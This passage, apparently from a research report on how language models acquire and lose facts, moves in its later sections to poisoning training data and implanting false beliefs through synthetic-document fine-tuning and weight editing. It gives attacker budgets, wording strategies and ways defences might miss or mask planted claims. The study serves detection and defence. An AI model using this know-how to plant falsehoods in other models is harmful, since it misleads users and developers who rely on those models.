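A simple mathematical model of memory shows how such interference could arise. In Kaplan and colleagues' account, every subject *x* has a key *k*ₓ, a list of *d* numbers that stands for the model's internal representation of it. Every answer *y* has a direction *u*_y, another list of *d* numbers. The memory *W* is the sum of all the stored pairings of keys with answers. To answer a question, the model computes a score for each possible answer and picks the highest:

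score of *y* for *x* = *u*_y · *W k*ₓ

In effect, every stored fact contributes its own answer to the output, and it contributes more the closer its subject's key is to the key in the question. When the question is about Milan, the stored fact about Milan has the most influence, but facts about similar places also contribute.

Now suppose that fine-tuning teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece. A single gradient step changes the memory by

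Δ*W* = η (*u*_Greece − ū) *k*_Bergadenaᵀ

Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average of all the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. The change is large while the model gives Greece a low probability and shrinks towards nothing as the model learns the answer. It also alters the score of Greece for Milan:

change for Milan = η × [*u*_Greece · (*u*_Greece − ū)] × [*k*_Bergadena · *k*_Milan]

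The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Bergadena's key overlaps heavily with Milan's, so Greece becomes a more likely answer for Milan. A code such as Loc_fcfb46ee produces an equally strong push towards Greece, but its key overlaps little with Milan's, so most of that push doesn't affect Milan.

Whether the model forgets where Milan is depends on Italy's lead over the next-best answer, which Kaplan and colleagues call the margin, *m*. One new fact will seldom overturn a comfortable margin. Many new facts push in different directions and partly cancel, but the typical size of the disturbance still grows with their accumulated overlap *S*, which is the number of new facts multiplied by their mean squared overlap with Milan. The result is

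probability of forgetting ≈ g( *m* / (η √(*S*/*d*)) )

where g is a function that falls as the quantity in brackets rises. Going from 10,000 new facts to a million multiplies *S* by 100 if the names are equally similar, and the disturbance by 10. A fact would then need ten times the margin to be equally safe.

The role of the margin fits other results in the paper. Accuracy on facts that the model knew less firmly, the "maybe known" grade of the 2024 experiment, fell from about 64% to 43%. For weakly known facts, however, training without new facts did more harm. Accuracy on them was about 14% after training on the mixture but only 4 or 5% after training on known facts alone.

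The formula is only a sketch for predicting which conditions will do more damage, not how much. Even so, one of its predictions is wrong if the measured similarities are used as the overlaps. A million codes with a mean similarity of 0.45 give an *S* of at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. Ten thousand name-like places give at most 10,000, even if every key were identical to Milan's. The codes should therefore do more damage, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. A likely reason is that all the keys share some component that inflates the raw similarity but has no effect on the choice of country. In that case, the true overlap of the codes could be close to zero.

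The derivation also assumes that keys stay fixed during fine-tuning, but they shift. Kaplan and colleagues tracked the representations of held-out places and found that they shifted by about 5% (one minus the cosine similarity to their starting point) in the first epoch, whichever names the model was learning. The shift stopped there with coded names but continued to about 11% with name-like places. This supports the idea that similar subjects disturb one another, but it also means the formula describes only part of how they do so.

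### When a whole kind of fact is new

Similarity between names can't explain everything Dang and colleagues observed. In one experiment, they replaced all the fine-tuning questions about one attribute of their invented people with questions about new people. The new names came from the same pools as the old ones, so they were equally similar for all four attributes, but the damage was uneven. When the birth years were new, accuracy on known birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2%, while accuracy on death years fell only from 65.0% to 61.8% and accuracy on university subjects barely changed.

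The damage also occurred in larger models. After one epoch, models with 8 billion and 32 billion weights lost 81% and 74% of their accuracy on the attribute whose training facts were new, but only 2 to 3% on the other attributes. In a smaller test with real Wikidata facts, the corresponding losses were 37% and 3%.

The new facts in the earlier runs, only about 50 in the smallest case, may not have caused all of the severe damage. Removing the known facts on the same attribute also deprived the model of practice at answering that type of question correctly. Either way, known examples of the same type seem to protect a model, much as replay did in the experiments by Zucchet and colleagues.

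Dang and colleagues found that as accuracy fell, the model attended less to the person's name and more to the surrounding words as it began its answer. A penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to its original state greatly reduced the damage to the affected attribute. This seems to contradict Zucchet and colleagues, who found attention patterns stable and attributed the damage to the feed-forward layers.

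Both may be right. In one run, Kaplan and colleagues froze the attention weights and trained only the feed-forward layers. Held-out accuracy still fell to 78.2%, practically the same as when they trained everything, so the damage doesn't require changes to attention weights. But attention depends on the output of the layers below, so altered feed-forward layers could shift a model's attention even if its attention weights stay the same.

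If the model relies more on the words around a name, the damage should spread to questions with similar wording. Dang and colleagues tested this with small reasoning tasks, such as working out whether a person's birth year is odd. Training the model on a task with new people reduced its accuracy on the same task by 25.6% on average. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions with nearly the same words but a different meaning, such as whether the year is even, and by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words.

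Much of the damage was also easy to repair. Dang and colleagues trained a model on new facts and added known ones only at the end, a method they call KnownPatch. When the known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy on questions about the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same known facts among the new ones helped less. Adding them at the end also improved accuracy on attributes they didn't cover, so the model can't simply have been relearning the answers. At least some of the old facts must still have been in the weights, but the model had become worse at retrieving them.

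### Two readings of the 2024 result

Gekhman and colleagues leaned towards the habit explanation. They suggested that accuracy fell on unrelated relations because the model had learned to generate answers without grounding them in its knowledge. Their experiment with "I don't know" labels also supports this explanation, since accuracy no longer declined when the model didn't have to answer the unknown questions.

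Interference can also explain the relabelling result. If training pushes the model towards "I don't know" for an unfamiliar place, it should do the same for similar familiar places, and some correct answers should turn into refusals. Consistent with this, the model answered slightly fewer questions with longer training, and its accuracy on those it answered didn't change. The damage to unrelated relations is harder to explain by similar names alone, but shared wording may have spread some of it. These relations also lost less than half as much as those in the training set, whereas a completely general habit would affect both about equally.

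A more selective habit is harder to rule out. The model might learn to guess whenever a subject looks like an ordinary place, but handle codes differently. Training on name-like subjects would then damage what the model knows about Milan and training on codes would not, as Kaplan and colleagues found, while intermediate names would do an intermediate amount of damage. Kang and colleagues' experiments suggest that fine-tuning can teach a model to use a default guess selectively.

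Two other results support interference as the explanation. Zucchet and colleagues' model was already overconfident about unfamiliar people before fine-tuning, so it did not need to learn the habit of answering questions about them. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model trained by self-distillation learned to answer nearly all the new questions and lost very little old knowledge, so practice at answering unfamiliar questions is not enough to cause the damage. On present evidence, interference is probably the main cause when the questions are short and factual, with some contribution from answering habits.

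### What a planted claim would disturb

None of these researchers tested poisoned data. The new facts they used were either true or harmless inventions, so any conclusions about what an attacker could do are inferences from the mechanism.

If interference builds up with the number of distinct new facts, one planted claim should disturb old facts only slightly. In the memory formula, a single new fact causes a hundredth of the disturbance of 10,000 equally similar ones, and 10,000 name-like places caused a drop of about 10 points. Repeating one claim in many documents differs from planting many claims because all the copies push the model in the same direction. Their effects don't cancel out, but each copy has less effect as the model learns the claim.

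The disturbance that does occur should mostly affect similar subjects, and it should be larger when the new claim contradicts firm knowledge. Suppose an attacker wants the model to place Milan in Greece, and that Italy currently leads Greece by 10 units of score. Training must shift the balance by more than 10 units. If Turin's key has an overlap of 0.5 with Milan's, the balance for Turin shifts by more than 5 units. If Italy leads by only 4 units for Turin, the model will place Turin in Greece as well. These numbers are made up, and ordinary training text about Turin would push the other way. But the example suggests that a developer who suspects a particular claim should also ask the model about similar subjects, because an unexplained error there could be a side effect of the attack.

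An attacker takes a larger risk of discovery by planting dozens of claims of a kind that the rest of the training data doesn't cover. Even then, Dang and colleagues' results suggest that scores on other kinds of fact would change very little, so a developer would have to test the same kind of fact as the planted claims to notice the damage.

A developer who doesn't want fine-tuning to add any facts has a more direct defence, which is to train only the attention layers. When Kaplan and colleagues did this, the model learned 1% of the new facts but still answered 94.6% of the known training questions correctly, and held-out accuracy stayed at 93.1%. This should block most planted claims that arrive as short questions and answers during fine-tuning. In an appendix on models of 7 and 8 billion weights, however, the researchers write that training the whole attention block was not restrictive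 enough and that only one of its components could be left trainable. Their detailed figures, which show that training the whole block works well, are for the small model.

Training only the attention layers as a defence might still let a planted behaviour through. The model adapted to the question format with its attention layers alone, and those layers may also be enough to learn a habit such as switching language. Attention-only training also has no effect on claims that entered during pretraining, and it is no use to a developer who wants the model to learn new facts.

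Self-distillation is meant for that developer. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on known facts for one epoch, to teach it the format, and kept a frozen copy as a "teacher". They then trained on the full mixture with a combined objective:

total loss = loss on the training answers + λ × divergence from the teacher

The divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the teacher's, and λ, set to 1 here, controls how much the divergence counts. Forgetting fell from about 15 points to about 2. Penalties on weight changes worked much less well, as expected from the memory formula, because they restrain all changes equally rather than targeting those that alter the scores of competing answers.

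With self-distillation, the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary fine-tuning. The method would therefore not stop an attacker from planting a claim about something new to the model. It might make the model slower to learn a claim that contradicts something it knows well, because the teacher would give the true answer a high probability, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test conflicting facts.

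Self-distillation could help an attacker by removing side effects that might have exposed the claim. In a trial on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary fine-tuning, but only 1.7 points below it with self-distillation. These figures are rough because the test had only 229 questions, but a developer would have good reason to prefer the self-distilled model whether or not someone had tampered with the data.

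## How repetition and rewording decide whether a fact is learned

Gekhman and colleagues presented each new fact as a single question and answer, repeated in the same words once per epoch. Other researchers have varied how often a model processes a fact and in how many forms, with very different results. One model could not answer questions about biographies it had processed 1,350 times, while another became more likely to use a word in unrelated answers after processing one strange text three times.

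### Reciting without answering

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, which gave the person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half, so the models had to draw the test answers from the biographies.

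| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

With one biography per person, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered fewer than one question in ten correctly. Over half of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name. A larger model with 682 million weights also failed, even after 1,350 passes over the biographies. Shuffling the sentences helped more than rewording them, which is a little surprising because shuffling adds no new vocabulary.

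To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from the model's internal activity at various points in the biography. When each person had one biography, the classifier was correct about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared. When each person had five shuffled versions, it was correct nearly every time as soon as the model had processed the name. The model trained on single biographies had linked the employer to all the preceding details together, roughly "someone born on 2 October 1996 who studied at MIT works at Meta". A question supplies only the name, so it lacks the other details the model needs to produce the employer.

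A large model trained on the web may cope better with a fact that appears in only one wording, because web text contains many questions and many people described in several ways. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% with only one biography each. Rewording the biographies of some people, whom they call celebrities, also raised accuracy on people whose biographies had only one version. But these advantages don't remove the problem, since Allen-Zhu and Li report that another group found the same failure in a pretrained Llama model with 7 billion weights.

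### Exposures and forgetting

An exposure is one occurrence of a fact during training, whether in a new text or a repeated one. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of knowledge a model can store after a given number of exposures. All the details of one invented person take 47.6 bits. Their models stored about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per weight after 100.

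*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) has since widened the estimate to between 2 and 4 bits per weight, based partly on a 2025 estimate of 3.6 by Morris and colleagues. Even at 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights can hold 14 billion bits, so it has room for one more claim. The difficulty is in exposing the model to the claim enough times.

A model learns much less from each exposure to a fact when most of its training text is junk. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, the training text had seven junk tokens for every useful one. Compared with a model that had 100 exposures to each useful fact and no junk, a model trained on this mix stored 20 times less useful knowledge after 100 exposures, 3 times less after 300, and 1.3 times less after 1,000. Starting every useful text with a special token, similar to a website's name, cut the 20-fold loss to 2-fold, even though nobody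 told the model which source was useful. This effect probably doesn't depend on whether the text is accurate, so labelling a source that repeats falsehoods might also help a model learn them.

These models learned only from synthetic text. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues measured the effect of single exposures in a more realistic setting. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish intermediate versions, and inserted passages about invented subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once. Others appeared ten times, 100 gradient steps (about 420 million tokens) apart, either in identical words or reworded each time. The researchers tracked the probability that the model gave to the correct endings of sentences copied from the passage, paraphrases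 of those sentences, and sentences that combined several of the passage's details.

After each exposure the probability jumped, then sank back. Identical copies produced bigger jumps, even on the paraphrased sentences, but the model forgot them faster, and 2,000 steps into the run the two methods were about level. If *R* is the share of the gain that survives at time *t* after the last exposure, the decline roughly follows

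*R*(*t*₂) − *R*(*t*₁) ≈ −*a* log₁₀(*t*₂/*t*₁)

A model with 7 billion weights that had already trained on 500 billion tokens lost about a quarter of its gain on copied sentences each time the interval grew tenfold after identical exposures (*a* = 0.25). It lost about a fifth after reworded ones (*a* = 0.21).

Extending the line to zero gives an estimate of when the model will have lost the whole gain. When the test uses copied sentences, the estimate is about 105 billion tokens for identical exposures and 234 billion for reworded ones. When the test uses paraphrased sentences, which matters more to a poisoner, rewording has no advantage: the estimates are 95 billion tokens for identical exposures and 87 billion for reworded ones. All four estimates extend far beyond the data, because the researchers observed forgetting for only about 6 billion tokens.

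Rewording therefore helped far less here than in the biography experiments. OLMo had already trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of varied text, which may have had the same effect as including the celebrities. The measurements also differ. Chang and colleagues tracked probabilities and did not test whether the model would give the answer when asked, so their results don't show that ten exposures are enough to teach a fact.

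The same experiment shows roughly how often a fact must recur to be learned. If the gap between mentions is too long, the model forgets each one before the next and the gains never add up. Recent open models have trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so a fact would need around 150 evenly spaced mentions to keep the gaps below 100 billion tokens. At the same stage of pretraining, estimates of the longest gap that still allowed learning ran from 13 to 52 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and from 87 to 760 billion for the larger one. The larger model also gained more from each exposure. Further pretraining did not make either model learn faster. Reducing the number of texts per gradient step from 2,048 to 128 made the longest allowable gap dozens of times shorter.

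### Teaching a finished model new material

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, compared two ways to add recent or specialised knowledge to a model after pretraining. They wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about US events that happened after the models' training data ended. Then they either fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text about the events or used retrieval, which finds relevant passages and places them in the prompt without changing the model's weights.

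Mistral 7B answered 48.1% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning, 50.4% after fine-tuning on the original text, and 58.8% after training with ten paraphrases of each passage. For Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning on the original text lowered the score from 35.3% to 21.9%, while training with the paraphrases raised it to 39.2%. In all three models tested, accuracy rose with every increase in the number of paraphrases. With retrieval, however, Mistral 7B scored 87.5%, so a single retrieved passage can affect a model's answers more than ten paraphrases of it in the training data. This is a reason to worry about falsehoods that a chatbot finds while searching.

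But paraphrasing has limits. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. Training on the original texts left the model slightly worse at answering multiple-choice questions about them. Repeated paraphrasing helped, but with diminishing returns, and the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens.

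Their own method, EntiGraph, generates more varied text. A language model first lists the people, places and ideas in a document, then writes passages about how pairs and triples of them relate. This expanded the 1.3 million tokens 350-fold, to 455 million. Two epochs of training on the generated text raised accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%. Retrieval without extra training gave 60.4%. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports the same expansion and the same estimate that the method provides 80% of the benefit of having the documents available.

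Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model of knowledge as links between things. If an article links A to B in one place and B to C in another, a language model trained on it may learn both links without learning that A is related to C. EntiGraph generates text that states this third link. If this explanation is right, accuracy should rise as the generated text covers more of the links implied by the source, then level off when none remain. A curve of that shape closely fits the measured scores.

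Many of the questions test understanding of articles around 5,000 tokens long, which takes much more than recalling one name, so the result doesn't show that every fact needs 350 times its own length in text. It does bear on how deeply a model can learn a claim. A poisoner who wants a model to reason from a false claim, and not merely repeat it, also has to supply text that spells out the claim's consequences. Documents written to implant a false belief rely on the same kind of variety.

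### Thousands of facts in a small adapter

Training on direct questions and answers can be much quicker. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones, called an adapter. If *W*₀ is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted matrix is

*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

where *B* is a tall, narrow matrix and *A* a short, wide one. The width of *B* is the adapter's rank. At rank 1, *B* is a single column and *A* a single row, so changing a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights takes 8,000 new numbers instead of 16 million.

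Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, used rank-1 adapters to teach Llama 3.1 8B between 1 and 3,000 facts it didn't know. After ten epochs, the model answered at least 98% of the trained questions correctly, whatever the number of facts. Ten paraphrases of each question made learning faster. Adding ten known facts for every new one slowed learning, and the model had learned only 48% of 3,000 new facts by the end. The fast learning therefore depended partly on training only on new facts, which is seldom the case in ordinary fine-tuning. The test used the same questions as the training, so it does not show how well the model would handle new wordings.

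The damage to old knowledge was sometimes large. The researchers sorted facts into three grades, much as Gekhman and colleagues did, and counted how many moved down a grade. The score for these drops was 0.053 after training on one new fact, 0.245 after ten and 0.148 after fifty. Adding ten known examples for each new fact reduced the ten-fact score to 0.158. Even a handful of new facts can evidently disturb a model when it trains on nothing else.

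The largest set held 3,000 facts, which may not be the limit. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) notes that earlier evidence about adapters came from particular examples or kinds of knowledge, and aims to measure their capacity in bits per trainable weight. It also argues that the 2 bits per weight found for whole models may not apply to adapters, because an adapter's weights act through a frozen network that limits what changing them can achieve.

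### Facts that work in one direction

Even when a model has learned a fact in many wordings, it may answer only half of the questions about it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They used 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, along with 30 paraphrases of each fact that kept the order. They then asked questions in wordings not in the training set.

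When the description came first in training, the model could supply the name 96.7% of the time. When the name came first, it could supply the description 50.0% of the time, partly because a description is harder to match exactly. In the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 0.1% and 0.0% respectively, and the model didn't give the correct name a higher probability than a random one. The researchers call this the reversal curse, meaning that training on "A is B" does not teach the model "B is A". A larger dataset and different training settings made no difference, and Llama models failed in the same way. If the sentence was in the prompt instead of the training data, models could easily reverse it.

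Suppose a poisoner wants a model to believe that Uriah Hawthorne, an invented person, composed *The Planets*, which is really by Gustav Holst. If every poisoned text puts Hawthorne's name before the piece, the model may credit him with it when someone asks about Hawthorne. But hardly anyone will ask about him, and people who ask who composed *The Planets* should still be told it was Holst. To change the answer they get, the training text has to mention the piece before Hawthorne's name. For the same reason, a developer who checks for a suspected claim by asking about it in only one direction can miss it.

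The reversal curse seems to come from predicting text in one direction. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping chosen parts such as names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. Ordinary web text usually states well-known facts in both orders, but Golovneva and colleagues note that the problem persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens, because many facts are rare and may appear in only one order.

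### Improbable statements that leak

A model can also apply what it learns from a text to unrelated subjects. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, during ordinary fine-tuning or continued pretraining. Each text contained one of 12 keywords. One text associated joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, the model also suggested vermilion as a colour for polluted water, sand and human skin.

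The researchers call this priming and measure it by how much more probable the keyword becomes in prompts that have nothing to do with the text:

priming = average of (probability after training ÷ probability before training)

A large score doesn't necessarily mean the model will say the word often. If the word's probability rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the score is 100, but the word is still rare. The effect was also much weaker when the prompts had a different theme from the text, for instance when the model was trained on a text about a colour and then asked about jobs. This resembles the interference between similar names, though here the new text disturbs a whole category of answers.

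The best predictor of priming was the probability that the model, before training, gave to the keyword at its position in the text. Priming usually occurred when this probability was below about one in 1,000, and there was very little when it was higher. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models and was already visible after three exposures spaced 20 gradient steps apart.

The three exposures for priming are not directly comparable to the hundreds in the biography experiments, because priming makes a word more likely across a category, whereas learning a fact ties one answer to one subject. The priming text was also one of only eight examples in a gradient step, while Chang and colleagues' passages shared each step with 2,048 sequences. A few odd sentences in a small fine-tuning set could therefore have visible effects that the same sentences in a pretraining corpus would not.

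This is mostly a drawback for a poisoner. If a claim contradicts firm knowledge, the model usually assigns a very low probability to the claim's answer. Text like this tends to leak into unrelated answers, an effect called priming, which could draw attention. But Sun and colleagues found that discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes reduced priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96%, and the model still learned the text. A defender who used this method would therefore remove a sign of the poisoning but leave the claim in place.

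### A budget for one fact

These results allow a rough estimate of what it takes to teach a model one new fact, such as who directed an invented film. The table assumes 100-token texts, ten epochs of fine-tuning, and one epoch of pretraining. The 1,000 exposures in pretraining come from Allen-Zhu and Li's capacity experiments and are probably more than a single fact needs.

| Stage and presentation | Texts | Tokens supplied | Exposures | Likely result |
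|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one wording | 1 | 100 | 10 | Answers the trained question; other wordings uncertain |
| Fine-tuning, 30 wordings | 30 | 3,000 | 300 | Answers 50 to 97% of new questions in the trained direction |
| Pretraining, one wording | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | Recites the text; answers about 10% of questions |
| Pretraining, five wordings in varied order | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | Answers about 97% of questions in the trained direction |

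Covering both directions would double the number of tokens needed for the second and fourth rows. The last two rows use the same number of tokens, so the difference in their results comes entirely from how the text varies. Developers routinely remove duplicates from pretraining data, which would reduce the thousand identical copies in the third row to one.

In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 100,000 tokens is one in 150 million. The pretraining percentages are optimistic at that scale, because they come from models trained only on biographies. The junk-data experiment suggests that models learn a fact much less well from 100 exposures when the corpus is mixed, and somewhat less well even from 1,000. Bigger models should learn more from each exposure, but nobody has measured how much more for models of current size.

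The budget also applies only to a fact that the rest of the training data doesn't contradict. Allen-Zhu and Li think it plausible that one pass through Common Crawl exposes a model to the capital of the United States a million times. If so, a thousand texts naming a different city would make up only about one in a thousand of the model's exposures to a claim about the capital.

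## False beliefs implanted on purpose with synthetic documents

A poisoner who can't outnumber a million true statements might do better with more control over the training. Synthetic document fine-tuning shows how much that control helps. In this method, researchers train an already trained model on thousands of machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. They choose the data, the number of epochs and the learning rate, and the model trains on the claim last. This gives them nearly as much control as an attacker who runs the whole training.

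### From one description to 40,000 documents

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, start with a detailed description of a world in which the false claim they want to implant is true. A language model lists the key facts in the description, proposes kinds of document that might mention them, such as news articles and textbook chapters, and writes many examples of each kind. It then revises the documents to remove inconsistencies with the description. The researchers fine-tune the target model on these documents as if they were more pretraining text, usually for one epoch on 40,000 documents.

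The researchers planted false claims in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and other models. They use "belief" loosely, to mean that a model behaves consistently with a claim in a wide range of contexts, and they measured it in four ways. Two were multiple-choice tests, one on the details of the false story and one that offered the true and false versions as options. The third was an open question, and another model graded the answer. In the last and most demanding test, the model read both versions in full and had to reason about which was more likely to be true.

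The fine-tuned models mostly followed the planted claims on the first three measures. On the last, their scores fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku learned from its documents that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. It used the false law to solve a physics problem, but chose the true one when given descriptions of both.

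Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models further on transcripts of mathematical reasoning and found no loss of the implanted beliefs. This suggests that poisoning could survive some later training, but the evidence is limited because text about mathematics doesn't contradict a false claim about, say, baking. Later training that included the true version would be a harder test.

The documents don't seem to have to be synthetic to work. When Wang and colleagues taught models about real news events, real articles worked about as well as synthetic documents with the same number of tokens.

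### Tests of how deep a belief goes

A model might pass all four tests and still repeat the claim only when asked about something closely related. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines belief depth as the degree to which a planted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. It measures this by whether the model uses the claim in distantly related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembles that for real knowledge.

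The researchers planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, training on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts for each. They compared this method with two others. The first was a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation. Claude wrote 20 of these, and the researchers used the most convincing one. The second was AlphaEdit, which changes the model's weights directly without training on documents.

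In the tests of use, the model had to do tasks in which the claim mattered indirectly. A model trained to state that cakes bake at 450°F, instead of the usual 350°F, had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. Fine-tuned and prompted models both applied the false temperature in such tasks, but directly edited models mostly did not.

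To challenge the false claim, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim, and had another model argue with it over four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up. Fine-tuned models usually kept to it, and some argued back with details from the invented story. In tests with Qwen3 32B, a model that reasons before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning did not consistently weaken the planted beliefs, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

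To look inside the model, Slocum and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's activity whether it represents a statement as true:

probability of "true" = σ(*w* · *a*)

Here *a* is the list of activations at one layer, *w* is a direction that the probe learns from known true and false statements, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. On most claims, ordinary probes classified the planted version as true and the real one as false. But they did the same for prompted models, which dropped the planted belief when challenged, so passing this test is weak evidence of a deep belief.

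In a stricter version, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a single Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They trained probes on these claims and 20 ordinary facts, holding out one topic each time for testing. Including true claims among those planted kept the probes from relying on signs that a statement came from synthetic documents. The probes still identified most of the false claims, but their success rate varied by class of claim.

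| Class | Example of a false claim | Use in distant tasks | Under challenge | Strict probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usual | Mostly holds | Misses all |
| Recent event within the training data | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usual | Mostly holds | Misses 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Usual | Mostly holds | Detects |
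| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Less reliable | Often fails | Detects |

The good results for recent events are partly due to how Slocum and colleagues chose the events. The true events were often surprising, so the unmodified model already found some of the false versions more plausible than the true ones. The researchers also discarded ambiguous answers to the open questions and the tasks, so the belief rates overstate how often a model clearly follows the claim.

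*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports much less spread into other tasks. Synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of a model's answers to direct questions, but not its answers to loosely related questions or its behaviour in downstream tasks. The topics may explain the difference. Code for an oven has to specify a temperature, so a false belief about the right temperature can change the code, whereas a more critical view of the gig economy need not affect any particular task.

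### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who already holds a model's weights can skip the documents. Weight editing treats a layer as the kind of memory that Kaplan and colleagues described, in which a matrix *W* turns the key for a subject into an answer. The editor looks for a change Δ that satisfies two conditions:

(*W* + Δ) *k*_subject ≈ *v*_new

(*W* + Δ) *k*_other ≈ *W k*_other

The first makes the subject produce the new answer, and the second leaves other stored facts alone.

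The best-known demonstration is PoisonGPT, from 2023. The French company Mithril Security edited the open model GPT-J so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon, then uploaded it to a public repository. The edit barely changed the model's score on a standard benchmark, so a user who checked only that score would not have noticed the change.

The PoisonGPT edit only had to change one short answer. Slocum and colleagues wanted to plant whole stories, which they had to break into single-sentence edits for AlphaEdit. They struggled to word these sentences, because the model can't connect a sentence to the others without context, but too much context makes the key represent the whole phrase instead of just the subject. The edited models often learned one aspect of the story without the rest, and adding more rewordings of each sentence didn't reliably help.

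Weight editing may therefore suit an attacker who wants the model to give one wrong answer to one kind of question, but an attacker who wants it to reason from the claim or defend it would do better to fine-tune the model, which the same access allows.

### Why claims against basic knowledge stay brittle

How plausible a model finds a claim before training predicts fairly well whether it will believe the claim afterward. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility as the probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. Across the 24 claims, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in most measures of belief after training.

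A likely explanation is that a basic fact is supported by everything the model has learned about its consequences. Under an inverse-cube law, doubling the distance between two bodies would cut the attraction to an eighth instead of a quarter, and planets could not keep stable elliptical orbits. The synthetic documents can assert the law and explain away a few such problems, but they don't change most of what the model knows about astronomy. A question that draws on this knowledge can then lead the model back to the true law. By contrast, very little else the model knows depends on whether a golfer changed tours.

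The true answer also seems to remain in the weights alongside the false one. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used the false law in physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. This fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that a model usually has more than one route to a fact. Training may have changed the route used for ordinary questions and left another intact.

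More training narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Belief in the egregious claims kept rising up to 40,000 documents, the largest number Slocum and colleagues compared. The variety of documents also mattered. When they kept the amount of training constant but used only 2,000 distinct documents, belief in one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50% on open questions, while belief in more plausible claims fell only a little.

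The researchers also added a notice to every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others, even though the model could easily recognise the documents as false when asked. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with more or less credible ones made no clear difference. Warnings that would put off a human reader may therefore do little to stop a model from believing a plausible falsehood.

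### How far a false belief spreads

A separate experiment with Llama 3 models of 3 billion and 8 billion weights measured how planting a false belief affects neighbouring beliefs. The researcher used between 40,000 and 80,000 synthetic documents to plant each of three false claims: wrong advice on baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the idea that the results of calculations depend on where on Earth someone does them. A probe then estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the model represented various statements as true.

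For each claim, the test included 20 neighbouring statements that the claim would make more likely, along with the opposite of each. For the claim about the dwarf planet, for example, one neighbouring statement was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025.

| Claim and model | Claim before and after | Change in neighbours | Change in opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking, 3B | 0.27 to 0.80 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
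| Baking, 8B | 0.09 to 0.47 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
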